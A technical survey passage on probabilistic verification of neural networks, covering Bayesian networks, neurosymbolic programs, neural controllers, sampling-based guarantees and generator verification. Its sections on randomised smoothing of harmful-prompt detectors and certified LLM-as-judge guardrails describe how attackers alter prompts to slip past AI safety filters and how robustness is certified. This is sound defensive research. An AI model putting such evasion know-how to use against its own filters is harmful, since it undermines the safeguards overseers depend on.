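In a Bayesian neural network, the weights are random. Training gives each weight a distribution, usually a normal one, and the program draws all the weights before it runs the network. To make a prediction, users average the output over many draws. Monte Carlo dropout is a related method that switches off random neurons at each run.

Treating every weight as an additional random input is possible but difficult, because a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons already has more than 2,300 weights, and the network multiplies random weights from different layers together.

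Which probability we want to bound also matters. Suppose the network computes w·x, where w is standard normal and x can be anything between −1 and 1, and the output should be at most 1.

- One draw of w is safe for every x only if w lies between −1 and 1, which has probability 0.683.
- For a single x, the probability of a safe output is at least 0.841, with the minimum at x = 1 and x = −1.
- The average output is 0 for every x, so a user who averages over w always gets a safe answer.

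Wicker and colleagues bounded the first of these probabilities in 2020. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues argue in *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) that this probability is stricter than necessary because users average over the weights. It would still be the right one for someone who draws the weights once and keeps them.

Berrada and colleagues bound averages by giving each layer its own, smaller problem. Suppose a random layer turns x into y, and we want an upper bound on the average of some function c(y). For any function λ,

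average of c(y) = average of (c(y) − λ(y)) + average of λ(y).

The first term on the right is at most the largest value of c(y) − λ(y) over all possible y. The second is at most the largest average of λ(y) that any x can produce. The sum of these two values is a sound bound for any λ. Deeper networks have one such function for each layer. These functions play the role of the Lagrange multipliers in constrained optimisation, so the method is called the functional Lagrangian.

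For example, let y = w·x with x between 0 and 1, let c be ReLU, and cut off the normal distribution of w at −3 and 3. Different choices of λ give these bounds on the average of ReLU(y):

| λ(y) | Bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| y/2 | 1.5 |
| y/2 + y²/4 | 0.49 |
| ReLU(y) | 0.40 (exact) |

The last choice doesn't help, because finding the largest average of ReLU(y) is the original problem. Berrada and colleagues therefore choose simple functions, mostly linear ones, and tune their coefficients by gradient descent. If the tuning is poor, the bound is loose but still valid, as long as the final evaluation is exact or too high.

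Their framework assumes that every layer's values are bounded, so they cut off each normal weight at three standard deviations. Without the cutoff at 3 in the example, y could be arbitrarily large, and the choice λ(y) = y/2 would give an infinite bound.

For a Bayesian network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, they certified robust classification for 74.6% of 500 handwritten digits, compared with 60.2% for bound propagation alone. This took about nine minutes instead of 16 seconds. They also tested whether a network is reliably less confident about images unlike its training data, even if someone slightly alters those images. They scored this by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 50% for random guessing. For their largest dropout network, the guaranteed AUC rose from 0% to 29.5%, while an actual attack reduced the AUC to 67.4%. The true worst case lies between 29.5% and 67.4%, so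 the guarantee doesn't rule out a detector that is worse than guessing.

### Is the cutoff harmless?

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, object that the cutoff removes most of the distribution. A single normal weight lies within three standard deviations of its mean in 99.73% of draws, but in a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, all the weights do so in only 0.1% of draws. Berrada and colleagues' bounds are sound for a program that redraws every weight outside the limits, but they are not guaranteed to hold for the original network.

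BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, works backwards from the output and needs no cutoff. For the last hidden layer, it finds a function that gives the network's average output for any values of that layer's neurons. It then averages this function over the weights of the layer before to get the corresponding function for that layer, and repeats this step back to the input. The exact functions would be too complicated to maximise, so BNN-DP encloses each one between piecewise linear functions.

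This is feasible because some of the averages have a formula. If a ReLU neuron receives a normal value with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output is

μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable and φ is its density. In the example above, x = 1 gives μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the average is 0.399. BNN-DP averages over the weights at every layer, whereas the functional Lagrangian allows for the worst weights within the cutoff.

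Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with Berrada and colleagues' method on networks fitted to a noisy sine function of two variables. With two hidden layers of 256 neurons, BNN-DP bounded the average output to an interval of width 0.376. Berrada and colleagues' method gave a width of 92, although it ignored most of the weight distribution. With three such layers, the widths were 14 and 2,882, so neither bound is of much use. On MNIST, BNN-DP certified perturbations about 1.1 to 2.1 times as large as the other method did for fully connected networks, but slightly smaller perturbations for convolutional networks.

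Both methods start after conditioning, with the Bayesian neural network's weight distribution already fixed. In theory, this distribution is the posterior given the training data, but in these experiments it is usually a normal distribution that a training algorithm has fitted to that posterior. The proofs do not bound the error of this fit. GuBPI bounds the posterior itself, but only for far smaller programs.

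### Networks that supply probabilities to a logical program

Some programs, called neurosymbolic, use a network only to interpret their input and leave the reasoning to ordinary code. For example, a network reads handwritten digits and the code adds them up. For each image, the network returns a probability for every possible digit, and these probabilities determine how likely each sum is. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès et al., 2026) computes such probabilities exactly or within certain bounds.

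Suppose the network reads the first digit as 7 with probability 0.9 and as 1 with probability 0.1. It reads the second as 8, 3 or 0, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We want the probability that the sum is at least 11. Here we could try all six combinations, but two eight-digit numbers have 10¹⁶ possible combinations of digits.

DPNL assigns one digit at a time and calls an oracle after each step. An oracle is a deterministic check of whether a finished output has the property. DPNL's oracle also accepts unfinished assignments, and it returns "always", "never" or "undecided".

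1. If the first digit is 1, the sum is at most 10, so the oracle returns "never". The upper bound falls from 1 to 0.9, and DPNL doesn't have to look at the second digit.
2. If the first digit is 7, the answer is "undecided", and DPNL tries values for the second digit.
3. 7 and 8 have the property, which raises the lower bound to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.
4. 7 and 3 do not, which lowers the upper bound to 0.9 − 0.27 = 0.63.

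If DPNL stops here, the probability certainly lies between 0.54 and 0.63, because a mass of 0.09 is still undecided. One more step, for 7 and 0, would give the exact answer, 0.54. DPNL bounds the probability in the same way as PV, but with partial assignments instead of boxes.

A more powerful oracle lets DPNL skip more of the search. The basic oracle runs the code on the partial assignment and returns "undecided" as soon as the code needs a missing value. It requires no extra work from the user, but it would miss the shortcut in step 1 because the addition needs both digits. A logical solver can find the shortcut, although each call takes longer.

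Users can also write their own oracle. To decide whether a route exists in a network of uncertain roads, it could return "always" once the roads known to be open form a route, and "never" if no route would exist even with every uncertain road open. The bounds are sound only if the oracle's definite answers are correct. DPNL does not check these answers, so the user has to ensure that they are correct.

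In Valentin and colleagues' tests with randomly generated digit probabilities, DPNL could add seven-digit numbers, while the established system ProbLog ran out of time. When they used DPNL to train digit-reading networks, exact inference took 0.03 seconds per example for two-digit numbers and 6.1 seconds for four-digit numbers. Stopping inference early reduced the four-digit time to 0.27 seconds with almost the same accuracy. For eight-digit numbers, only the version with a time limit finished.

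A certified interval can still be too wide to be useful. On a task with 4 × 4 Sudoku grids, a limit of 0.06 seconds per example produced a classifier with 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing. With 0.08 seconds, accuracy was 88%.

DPNL takes the network's outputs as given, so its proof covers the code around the network but not the network itself. In the example, 0.9 is the network's confidence that a particular image shows a 7. If the network is overconfident, DPNL still computes a correct bound, but on a probability that doesn't match how often the answer is right. DPNL also assumes that the digits are independent once the image is fixed.

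A network verifier could close this gap. If bound propagation showed that, for every slightly altered image, the first probability lies in [0.85, 0.95] and the second in [0.5, 0.7], the sum would be at least 11 with a probability of at least 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. DPNL's algorithm does not include this step.

### Networks inside loops

A neural controller is a network that a program calls repeatedly. Each time, it reads the state of a system, such as a vehicle's position, and chooses an action. That action and random disturbances together determine the next state. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) uses a supermartingale or a similar certificate as the proof of safety, which a learner proposes and a solver checks.

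In the following program, x is a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and a two-neuron network computes the steering correction u:

```
x = 1
while x < 10:
    u = (ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 4)) / 2
    x = x - u with probability 0.8, otherwise 2x
```

The function V(x) = x/10 is the obvious certificate for bounding the probability that the vehicle ever reaches a distance of 10. Up to x = 4, the controller's correction is x/2, so the average distance after one round decreases to 0.8 · x/2 + 0.2 · 2x = 0.8x. Because the correction never exceeds 2, the average for larger x is 1.2x − 1.6. This is more than x once x is above 8, so the certificate fails there.

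A certificate that levels off at 8 does work:

V(x) = (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 8))/8.

The certificate V equals x/8 up to x = 8 and 1 after that, so it cannot rise on average anywhere. The probability of reaching 10 is therefore at most V(1) = 0.125, while the true value is about 0.007. To confirm this, a solver has to consider the on-off patterns of the controller and the certificate together, which is easy when each has two neurons but may not be when each has hundreds.

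Abate describes methods that train the controller and the certificate together, including the tool FOSSIL. If the check fails, the learner can change the controller as well as the certificate. This helps when designing a new system, but is less useful for judging a controller already in operation, since the proof may end up applying to a different controller.

The solver also needs a formula for the whole system. If a component can only be observed through its inputs and outputs, a version by Rickard and colleagues replaces the solver with samples, but its guarantee is statistical. Another approach replaces the system with a finite model whose error is known and checks it with a standard probabilistic model checker, but the number of states grows quickly with the size of the system. Scalability is an acute need for certificates too, according to Abate.

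### Why the proofs do not combine

It seems natural to verify the network first and then use the result in a proof about the rest of the program. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this plan for programs without randomness. The first step is to prove a property of the network. The second is to show that a suitable form of the property still holds when the program converts real data into the network's inputs and converts the outputs back. The last is to derive the property of the whole program.

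The plan is harder to carry out with probabilities because a bound applies only to the input distribution used in its proof. PV showed that one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks violates a safety property for less than 2% of inputs drawn uniformly from a region. In flight, the network's advice affects where the aircraft goes next, so the inputs are no longer uniform after the first round, and the advice might lead the aircraft to inputs that violate the property. A proof about a loop would need a bound for every state the program can reach. If the failure probability were at most 0.001 in each of these states, 100 rounds would fail with probability at most 0.1.

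Passing on ranges of values instead of a distribution avoids this problem but loses precision. Separate ranges for a generator's outputs don't record that they all depend on the same z, so the bounds widen as they did for s − s in the second section. PROLIP loses precision in this way at every layer of the generator.

Analysing everything in one step would avoid the handover, but few solvers are suited to it. The tools that verify networks with thousands of neurons require a fixed list of layers. Z3 can analyse the body of a loop, but the trained certificates in the third section that it checked had at most four hidden neurons. Ordinary software verifiers accept both loops and network code, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that they struggle with the scale and complexity of network code.

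Input formats also make it harder to combine network verifiers with tools for probabilistic programs. Network verifiers typically read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. Together, these formats can refer to only one network at a time, and a VNN-LIB query limits the values of inputs and outputs but doesn't specify their distributions. GuBPI and Caesar, which analyze probabilistic programs, each have their own programming language. A user who combines the two kinds of tool therefore has to translate between their formats, and a mistake in the translation could invalidate the result.

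The translation is difficult to check because neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX formally defines what its expressions mean. The ONNX documentation, for example, describes the convolution operator in a single sentence. Another difficulty is what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. For example, a program may have a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 1 or 0. Verifiers usually allow every number in between as well, because checking the two cases separately takes more computation. This is safe for a claim about all inputs, since anything proved for the whole interval also holds for 0 and 1. To calculate a probability, however, the tool also needs the probability of each value, which the interval [0, 1] does not provide.

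Two newer specification languages solve part of the problem. CAISAR can describe properties of several networks and send them to different verifiers. Vehicle lets users state a property in terms of the original data and can export the proved result to Agda, a proof assistant, for use in a larger proof about the system. Cordeiro and colleagues regard probabilistic programming as a separate line of work, but they think neural networks would benefit from a probabilistic specification language, and they mention ProbCompCert as an early example.

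## What do sampling-based guarantees establish?

Sampling avoids most of the trouble with combining proofs, because a tool can run the whole program, including its networks and loops, and count how often the output has the property. The tool doesn't need access to the network's parameters or a translation into a verifier's format. But an unlucky sample can give a misleading estimate, so sampling provides a statistical guarantee instead of sound bounds.

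### What "99% confidence" says

Suppose we run the running example 1,000 times and find x ≤ 2 in 933 of the runs. The Clopper–Pearson method turns such a count into an interval. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use it to bound how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. For k successes in n runs and an allowed error α, the lower limit ℓ and the upper limit u are the solutions of

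Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n,i) · ℓⁱ · (1 − ℓ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2 and Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n,i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2.

With k = 933, n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the interval is [0.910, 0.952], which contains the true value of 0.9332. Only one experiment in 200 would produce 933 or more successes if the true probability were 0.910, and the same is true of 933 or fewer if it were 0.952.

The 99% means that if many people each ran the program 1,000 times and computed an interval, we would expect at least 99% of the intervals to contain 0.9332. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that people often misread it as the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. That probability would require a prior distribution for the true value, which Clopper–Pearson doesn't use.

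This difference matters when good programs are rare. Suppose a company tests 1,000 programs at 99% confidence, and only ten of them meet the safety requirement. Up to 1% of the 990 bad programs, or about ten, could pass by luck. Even if all ten good programs pass, about half of the certified programs would be bad.

Many evaluations of language models use a simpler interval, the success rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers every question correctly, the interval shrinks to a single point. Clopper–Pearson intervals avoid both problems but are usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for benchmarks. For a guarantee, Clopper–Pearson is safer because its coverage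 never falls below the stated level.

### How many runs it takes

Hoeffding's inequality tells us in advance how many runs we need. If n independent runs each give a value between 0 and 1, then

P( |average of the runs − true average| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an allowed error probability δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). To estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 99% confidence, we need about 26,500 runs. This number doesn't depend on how many inputs or neurons the network has, although each run of a larger network takes more computation. Hoeffding's bound is cruder than Clopper–Pearson because it allows for the worst case, a true probability of one half. For our 1,000 runs, it gives 0.933 ± 0.051.

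Increasing precision takes many more runs than increasing confidence. Halving ε takes four times as many runs. With ε unchanged, the same increase in runs reduces the allowed chance of error from one in a hundred to about one in a billion.

Certifying a lower failure rate takes more runs. If none of n runs fails, the one-sided 95% upper limit p on the failure rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. A two-sided interval uses 0.025 instead, which gives about 3.7/n. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million with the one-sided limit therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. With the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, it would take about 1.8 trillion.

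A program can fail this test even if it is ten times more reliable than required. With a true failure rate of one in ten million, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million runs. A test that tolerates one failure needs about 4.7 million runs.

The lower limit has the opposite problem, since it stays at zero until a failure occurs. Nazeri and colleagues sampled a language model's answers to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7, so the lower limit was zero, but they saw four at 1.0, and the interval jumped after each one.

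### Inputs and hidden states

The meaning of a guarantee depends on what the tool samples. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) samples the inputs of a fixed network. It rewrites the property so that an output of at least 0 is safe. Its tool, ε-ProVe, draws n inputs from a box and marks the box as safe if the smallest output is at least 0, or as unsafe if the largest is negative. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on the parts.

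A box that ε-ProVe marks as safe may still contain unsafe inputs. If n random inputs from the box all pass, the guarantee is that at least a share R of the box is safe, with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. This is the same rule as for runs without a failure, since Rⁿ is the probability that all n inputs pass when only a share R of the box is safe. If 459 inputs all pass, we can be 99% confident that at least 99% of the box is safe. In an illustration, Marzari and colleagues mark a box as completely safe after two samples, which at 99% confidence only show that at least 10% of it is safe.

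Unlike a single overall count, the boxes show where the failures are. Marzari and colleagues suggest that developers could use this information to retrain the network on the unsafe areas.

Recurrent networks are harder to sample because their behaviour also depends on a hidden state, a list of numbers in which the network stores what it has seen so far. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a paper of May 2026, Marzari and Marchesini ask how often a network that steers an agent through a grid would hit an obstacle from a given position. They could draw hidden states uniformly at random, but most of those could never arise in operation. Their tool, RNN-ProVe, therefore records the hidden states that occur during training and uses them to train a classifier, which then filters out the implausible ones. These are the violation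 rates they found with a million candidates:

| Grid | Without the filter | RNN-ProVe | Margin at 99% confidence | Slow reference method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | ±1.0 points | 1.43% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | ±1.05 points | 13.01% |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% | ±2.61 points | no result in 45 minutes |

Without the filter, the estimate for the smallest grid is about 17 times too high because the samples come from the wrong distribution. Drawing a million samples makes the sampling error tiny but doesn't correct this bias. With the filter, RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds per grid, while the reference method needed between 3 and 18 minutes for the two smaller grids.

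The margin combines sampling error with the classifier's error, and Marzari and Marchesini bound each with Hoeffding's inequality. In their worked example, a total margin of 5 points at 99.9% confidence takes about 10,400 draws for each error. But the margin may not fully cover the classifier's mistakes. On the largest grid, the classifier was wrong on 1.64% of its test examples, and only 12.7% of the candidates passed the filter. If it wrongly let through 1.64% of all candidates, these would make up 13% of the hidden states that RNN-ProVe kept, far more than the margin allows for.

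RNN-ProVe weights every plausible hidden state equally, however often it occurs in operation, so its result is also not a crash rate. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well training covered the plausible states, and that the method works poorly for very rare violations.

### Trajectories

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, April 2026) samples whole trajectories of a physical system, such as a drone with a random starting point and random controls, to find a set that contains nearly all the states the system can be in at a given time. The diffusion model helps to build this set, much as the trained certificates in the third section help to build a proof, and is not itself the program under test.

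1. They simulate many trajectories and use 60% of them to train a diffusion model on the system's states.
2. They give each state a score. They add a little noise to the state, let the model estimate that noise, and measure the error. Familiar states usually have low scores.
3. They choose a cutoff for the score with a separate 20% of the trajectories. The set consists of all states with scores up to the cutoff.

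The Learn Then Test procedure tests, for each candidate cutoff, whether the data rule out a miss rate above 0.1%, and chooses the lowest cutoff that passes. This guarantees, with 80% confidence, that the set misses at most 0.1% of the states at every time step. The 80% confidence level is much lower than the usual 95% or 99%.

The model's quality does not affect the guarantee. For an oscillator with two state variables, the measured miss rate was 0.08% whether Huang and colleagues trained on ten trajectories or a million. But the overlap between the set and the states that the system really reaches, which is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.07 with ten trajectories to 0.887 with a million. A bad model therefore gives a set that is valid but far too large.

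The largest experiment used a simulated chemical reaction with 8,192 state variables. The set missed 0.008% of the states, and in 491 of 500 repetitions with different splits of the data, the miss rate stayed below 0.1%. But the sample sizes in the paper seem too small for the theorem. The experiment used 2,000 of its 10,000 trajectories to choose the cutoff. Even if the set contains all 2,000, there would be a 13.5% chance of that result with a true miss rate of 0.1%. The theorem requires that chance to be at most 0.4% at each of the 50 time steps, which would take about 5,500 trajectories. The low miss rates suggest that the set is good, but they don't establish the theorem's guarantee.

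### Prompts

A language model's prompt and answer can both be random. Nazeri and colleagues fix the prompt and sample answers. *Lumos* (2025) instead draws independent prompts from a chosen distribution and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of prompts that get a safe answer. *BEAVER* (2025) combines a bound that holds with certainty for each prompt with a Clopper–Pearson interval computed from 300 sampled prompts.

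An average over prompts can hide individual prompts with a much higher rate of harmful answers. If 1% of prompts always lead to harmful answers and the rest never do, the overall rate is 1%, but the rate for each prompt in that 1% is 100%. However, a guarantee for one prompt doesn't apply to the same request in different words.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input and averages the network's answers. This gives a guarantee for every small change to the input, including changes an attacker chooses. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to detectors that flag harmful prompts. One version makes noisy copies of a prompt by masking each token with probability β. The smoothed detector flags the prompt if the original detector flags at least a share τ of the copies.

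Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the noise masks all the positions where the original and the altered prompt differ, and then the noisy copies are identical. If the detector flags a share p of the original's noisy copies, it must therefore flag at least

p − (1 − βᵈ)

of the altered prompt's noisy copies. If this number is at least τ, the attack fails, whatever tokens the attacker chose. The proof treats the detector as a black box.

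The true p is unknown, so Chen and colleagues estimate it from a million noisy copies per prompt and use the 99% Clopper–Pearson lower limit. They need this many because, with β = 0.1 and τ = 0.000046, p must be at least 99.905% to certify three replacements and at least 99.995% to certify four. If the detector flags all of 10,000 copies, the lower limit is 99.954%, which is enough for three replacements but not four. If it flags all of a million, the limit is 99.9995%, which is enough for four. Five cannot be certified with these settings, because 0.1⁵ is smaller than τ.

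Chen and colleagues had limited computing power, so they tested only 50 short harmful requests. Each combination of detector and noise type still required 50 million noisy copies. A detector based on GPT-4o withstood an average of 2.00 token replacements when the noise consisted of masks and 2.02 when it consisted of random tokens. Chen and colleagues judged by hand that an attacker could change an average of 2.12 tokens before a request might lose its harmful meaning, so there is little room for improvement on such short prompts.

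These numbers depend on the very low threshold, since the smoothed detector flags a prompt if it flags just one noisy copy in about 22,000. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1, the certified number fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using harmless prompts but did not independently measure how often it causes false alarms. The guarantee covers only replacements, not insertions or deletions.

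Smoothing can need far fewer samples for images, because developers can use normally distributed noise. Chen and colleagues derive the classical result that if the correct answer has probability p under such noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier withstands any change of size up to σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the second section. At 99.9% confidence, a thousand correct answers certify a size of about 2.5σ, and a million certify about 4.4σ, which is less than twice as large. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses at most 1,000 samples and measures how much accuracy and certified size decrease with fewer.

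### What has to be true

None of these methods need annotations, and most only need to run the model. But they rely on assumptions that the tool often cannot check.

Both formulas require independent runs. If a tester draws 100 prompts and samples 50 answers to each, the 5,000 answers are not independent, because answers to the same prompt tend to be good or bad together. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem for benchmarks with several questions about one text. Huang and colleagues avoid it by assigning whole trajectories, not single states, to training or calibration.

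Conditioning makes independence harder to achieve. Restarting the program after each failed observation gives independent draws from the posterior, but it discards runs. If we observe x ≥ 1 in the running example, only 16% of the runs remain, so 1,000 usable runs take about 6,300 attempts. If an observation has a probability of one in a billion, this method is impractical. Markov chain Monte Carlo is usually more efficient, but each draw depends on the previous one. If the program weights its runs, Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the weights have a known upper bound.

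The guarantee also requires that inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose a model fails on 10% of long prompts and never on short ones. If 1% of the test prompts are long, the measured failure rate will be about 0.1%, but the rate in use will be 3% if 30% of users' prompts are long. More test runs on the same distribution would not reveal this. The problem affects smoothing less because the developers generate the noise.

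Testers have to choose the program, the property and the number of runs before they see the results. Someone who keeps sampling until the confidence interval looks good can get a false result much more often than the stated confidence suggests. Choosing the best of several candidate programs has the same effect. If 20 bad programs each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 64%.

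*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* handles such a choice correctly. This 2026 paper compares several prompts for a language model that decides which inputs to block, and bounds how many attacks each prompt misses. It fixes the candidates before using the certification data and gives each an equal share of the allowed error probability. This is called a Bonferroni correction, and it requires relatively few extra attacks. To certify a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, one candidate needs 300 attacks without a miss. With 20 candidates, the number is about 600. Chen and colleagues make no such correction. Each of their 50 bounds holds with 99% confidence, but the guaranteed confidence that all 50 hold is only about 61%.

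### A tight statistical bound or a loose certain one?

For high-risk applications, Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty to bounds that hold only with high probability. The risk of an unlucky sample is a weak reason for this preference, because several times as many runs can make that risk negligible. A wrong input distribution is often the greater danger, and it affects both kinds of bound equally.

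If the network is large and failures are not too rare, a statistical bound is usually more useful. PV, the branch-and-bound method from the fourth section, settled none of the problems for a convolutional network with 784 inputs. A thousand runs would have been enough to estimate the probability in each problem to within 0.051 at 99% confidence.

For programs with few random inputs, bounds that hold with certainty can be far better than statistical ones. In the running example, 14 cuts narrow PV's interval to less than 0.0001, while a 99% Clopper–Pearson interval of that width takes about 165 million runs. PV also sometimes beat ε-ProVe on the ACAS Xu networks.

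Bounds that hold with certainty are also the only practical choice for extremely rare failures. For the robot in the third section, a short calculation showed that the probability of getting past 100 is at most about 10⁻¹⁹. Establishing the same bound by sampling would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs without a failure.

A failure rate of one in a million may be acceptable when inputs are random, but an attacker can search for an input that fails and use it every time. A box that ε-ProVe has marked as safe may still contain such an input, while a box that PV has proved safe does not.

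## How far does verification reach for image and trajectory generators?

The methods that bound a network's output with certainty apply to generators in principle, because the distribution of the latent variable is known. The difficulty of the proof depends on how the generator computes its output. A decoder runs once per image. So does the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), but it is trained alongside a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model applies its network many times, often with new random numbers at each step. A flow model also moves from noise to an image in small steps, but it draws random numbers only at the start.

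A verifier can treat a decoder or a GAN generator as an ordinary network with normally distributed inputs. A diffusion sampler that runs its network for 50 steps amounts to a network 50 times as deep. If every step adds noise, the sampler also has 51 random inputs for each number in the image.

### What to prove about an image

To be verified, a property must be a yes-or-no condition that a machine can evaluate. Nobody has a formula for "a realistic face", so researchers verify substitute properties.

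One substitute is the label that a classifier assigns to the generator's output, as in the fifth section. The proof then shows only that the classifier assigns the intended label. If the classifier labels smears as faces, a generator that produces smears can pass verification.

When there is a correct image to compare with, as in image compression, the property can be a limit on the average error per pixel. Such a limit can allow a large local error. If black is 0 and white is 1, an average error of 0.08 in a 32 × 32 pixel image allows a 9 × 9 patch to be completely wrong.

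Properties are easier to state for generators that plan robot or vehicle routes, because each output is a position at a known time. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, can express "always stay at least 1 m from the wall" and "eventually reach the goal". It also gives each trajectory a score, called the robustness, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. For "always", the score is the smallest margin along the trajectory, and for "eventually" it is the largest. If a robot's distances from the wall are 3, 1.2 and 2 m, the first formula has a robustness of 0.2.

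### The first bounds on decoders

An early formulation of the problem comes from Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*. Their model f takes a latent variable z and a second input x that the user supplies, as in a conditional autoencoder. They require that, for every x in a given range,

P( c·f(x, z) + d ≥ 0 ) ≤ ε,

where only z is random, and c and d are constants that define what counts as a failure.

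Their upper bound on the failure probability has two parts:

- the probability that z falls outside a chosen box
- the probability that a linear function of z, which lies above c·f(x, z) + d everywhere in the box, is at least 0.

Both are easy to compute, the second in the same way as in PROVEN.

In the running example, a failure is an output above 2, which has a probability of 0.0668. If the box is z from −3 to 3, the line (5z + 15)/6 from the fourth section gives a bound of 0.7257 + 0.0027 = 0.7284. If the box instead runs from −3 to just below 1.5, the output stays below 2 throughout the box, and the bound is only the probability that z falls outside it, 0.0682. Dvijotham and colleagues use gradient descent to choose the box and the linear function together. The bound is valid even if they are chosen badly, but it is looser.

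They tested this on a small neural process, a model that predicts an unknown function from a few of its points. Its decoder had three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the functions were cumulative distributions, which never decrease. The limits they proved with 99% probability rose from left to right, as they should for such functions. They left conditional autoencoders and GANs to future work.

Two years later, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, verified a much larger face decoder by considering far fewer latent values. Their tool, ApproxLine, works on the straight line between two latent vectors. The decoded images along the line show a gradual change, such as a head turning from left to right. ApproxLine bounds the probability that a classifier correctly labels the image decoded from a random point on the line.

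A linear layer keeps a line straight, and a ReLU layer bends it wherever a neuron switches on or off. ApproxLine cuts the line at these points and gives each piece a probability in proportion to its length. If z in the running example is uniformly distributed between 0 and 3, there are three pieces:

| z | Probability | x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 1/2 | rises from 0 to 3 |
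| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | rises from 3 to 4 |

Two thirds of the middle piece has x ≤ 2, so the probability is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, with no error at all.

A deep decoder cuts the line into too many pieces to store. ApproxLine therefore replaces each group of short neighbouring pieces with a box that contains it. It keeps the box's total probability, but not how that probability is spread inside. A box around the first two pieces above would cover every x from 0 to 3, and the bounds would widen to [0, 2/3]. The bounds usually widen much less because the tool mostly boxes short pieces.

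The decoder had 74,128 neurons and produced 64 × 64 pixel faces from 32 latent numbers. The classifier had 24,676 neurons and recognised 40 attributes. For 100 pairs of photographs, the bounds were on average less than 0.002 apart and took under 30 seconds to compute. Without boxes, the computation often ran out of memory. Methods that enclose all the images in one convex set proved nothing. Such a set contains the pixel-by-pixel average of any two of its images, including the average of a head facing left and a head facing right, which is a blur that the decoder would never produce.

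For one turning head, Mirman and colleagues proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay the same along the entire line. The classifier is correct about "no beard" on between 83.522% and 83.528% of a line that adds a moustache to a face. These bounds are tight, but they don't measure how often the decoder fails in normal use, because a randomly drawn latent variable lands on any given line with probability 0.

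### Drawing only from proven regions

Boxes of latent values do have a positive probability. Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, use them to change a generator so that it always meets a formula in signal temporal logic. Their method leaves the trained network as it is and replaces only the distribution of z:

1. Draw a random z and move it by gradient ascent towards trajectories with a higher robustness.
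2. Put a small box around the result, 0.01 to each side in every coordinate. Use CROWN to check that every z in the box gives a trajectory that meets the formula.
3. Widen the box by 0.005 on each side and check again. Stop when the check fails or the box would overlap another one.
4. Repeat this from new starting points, for at most 20 boxes with a GAN and 5 with a diffusion model.
5. From then on, draw z only from these boxes, using the original normal distribution cut off at their sides.

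Any two latent vectors inside the boxes keep their relative likelihood, so the new generator doesn't favour strange trajectories over ordinary ones.

In the running example, with the property x ≤ 2 and a starting point of 0, the box could grow to [−1.5, 1.5], and the changed program would always satisfy the property. Under the original distribution, the box has probability 0.866, which is a sound lower bound on the probability that the original program satisfies the property. The true probability is 0.933.

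Giacomarra and colleagues tested four tasks: crossing a U-shaped maze, turning left at a crossroads, reaching a goal behind obstacles, and flying a drone between buildings. Here is the share of GAN-generated trajectories that met the formula:

| | Maze | Crossroads | Obstacles | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 8% | 27% | 11% | 47% |
| Gradient search for each trajectory | 100% | 72% | 96% | 99% |
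| Certified boxes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the original generator's trajectories hit obstacles, although none of the training examples did. A generator trained on good data evidently still needs to be checked.

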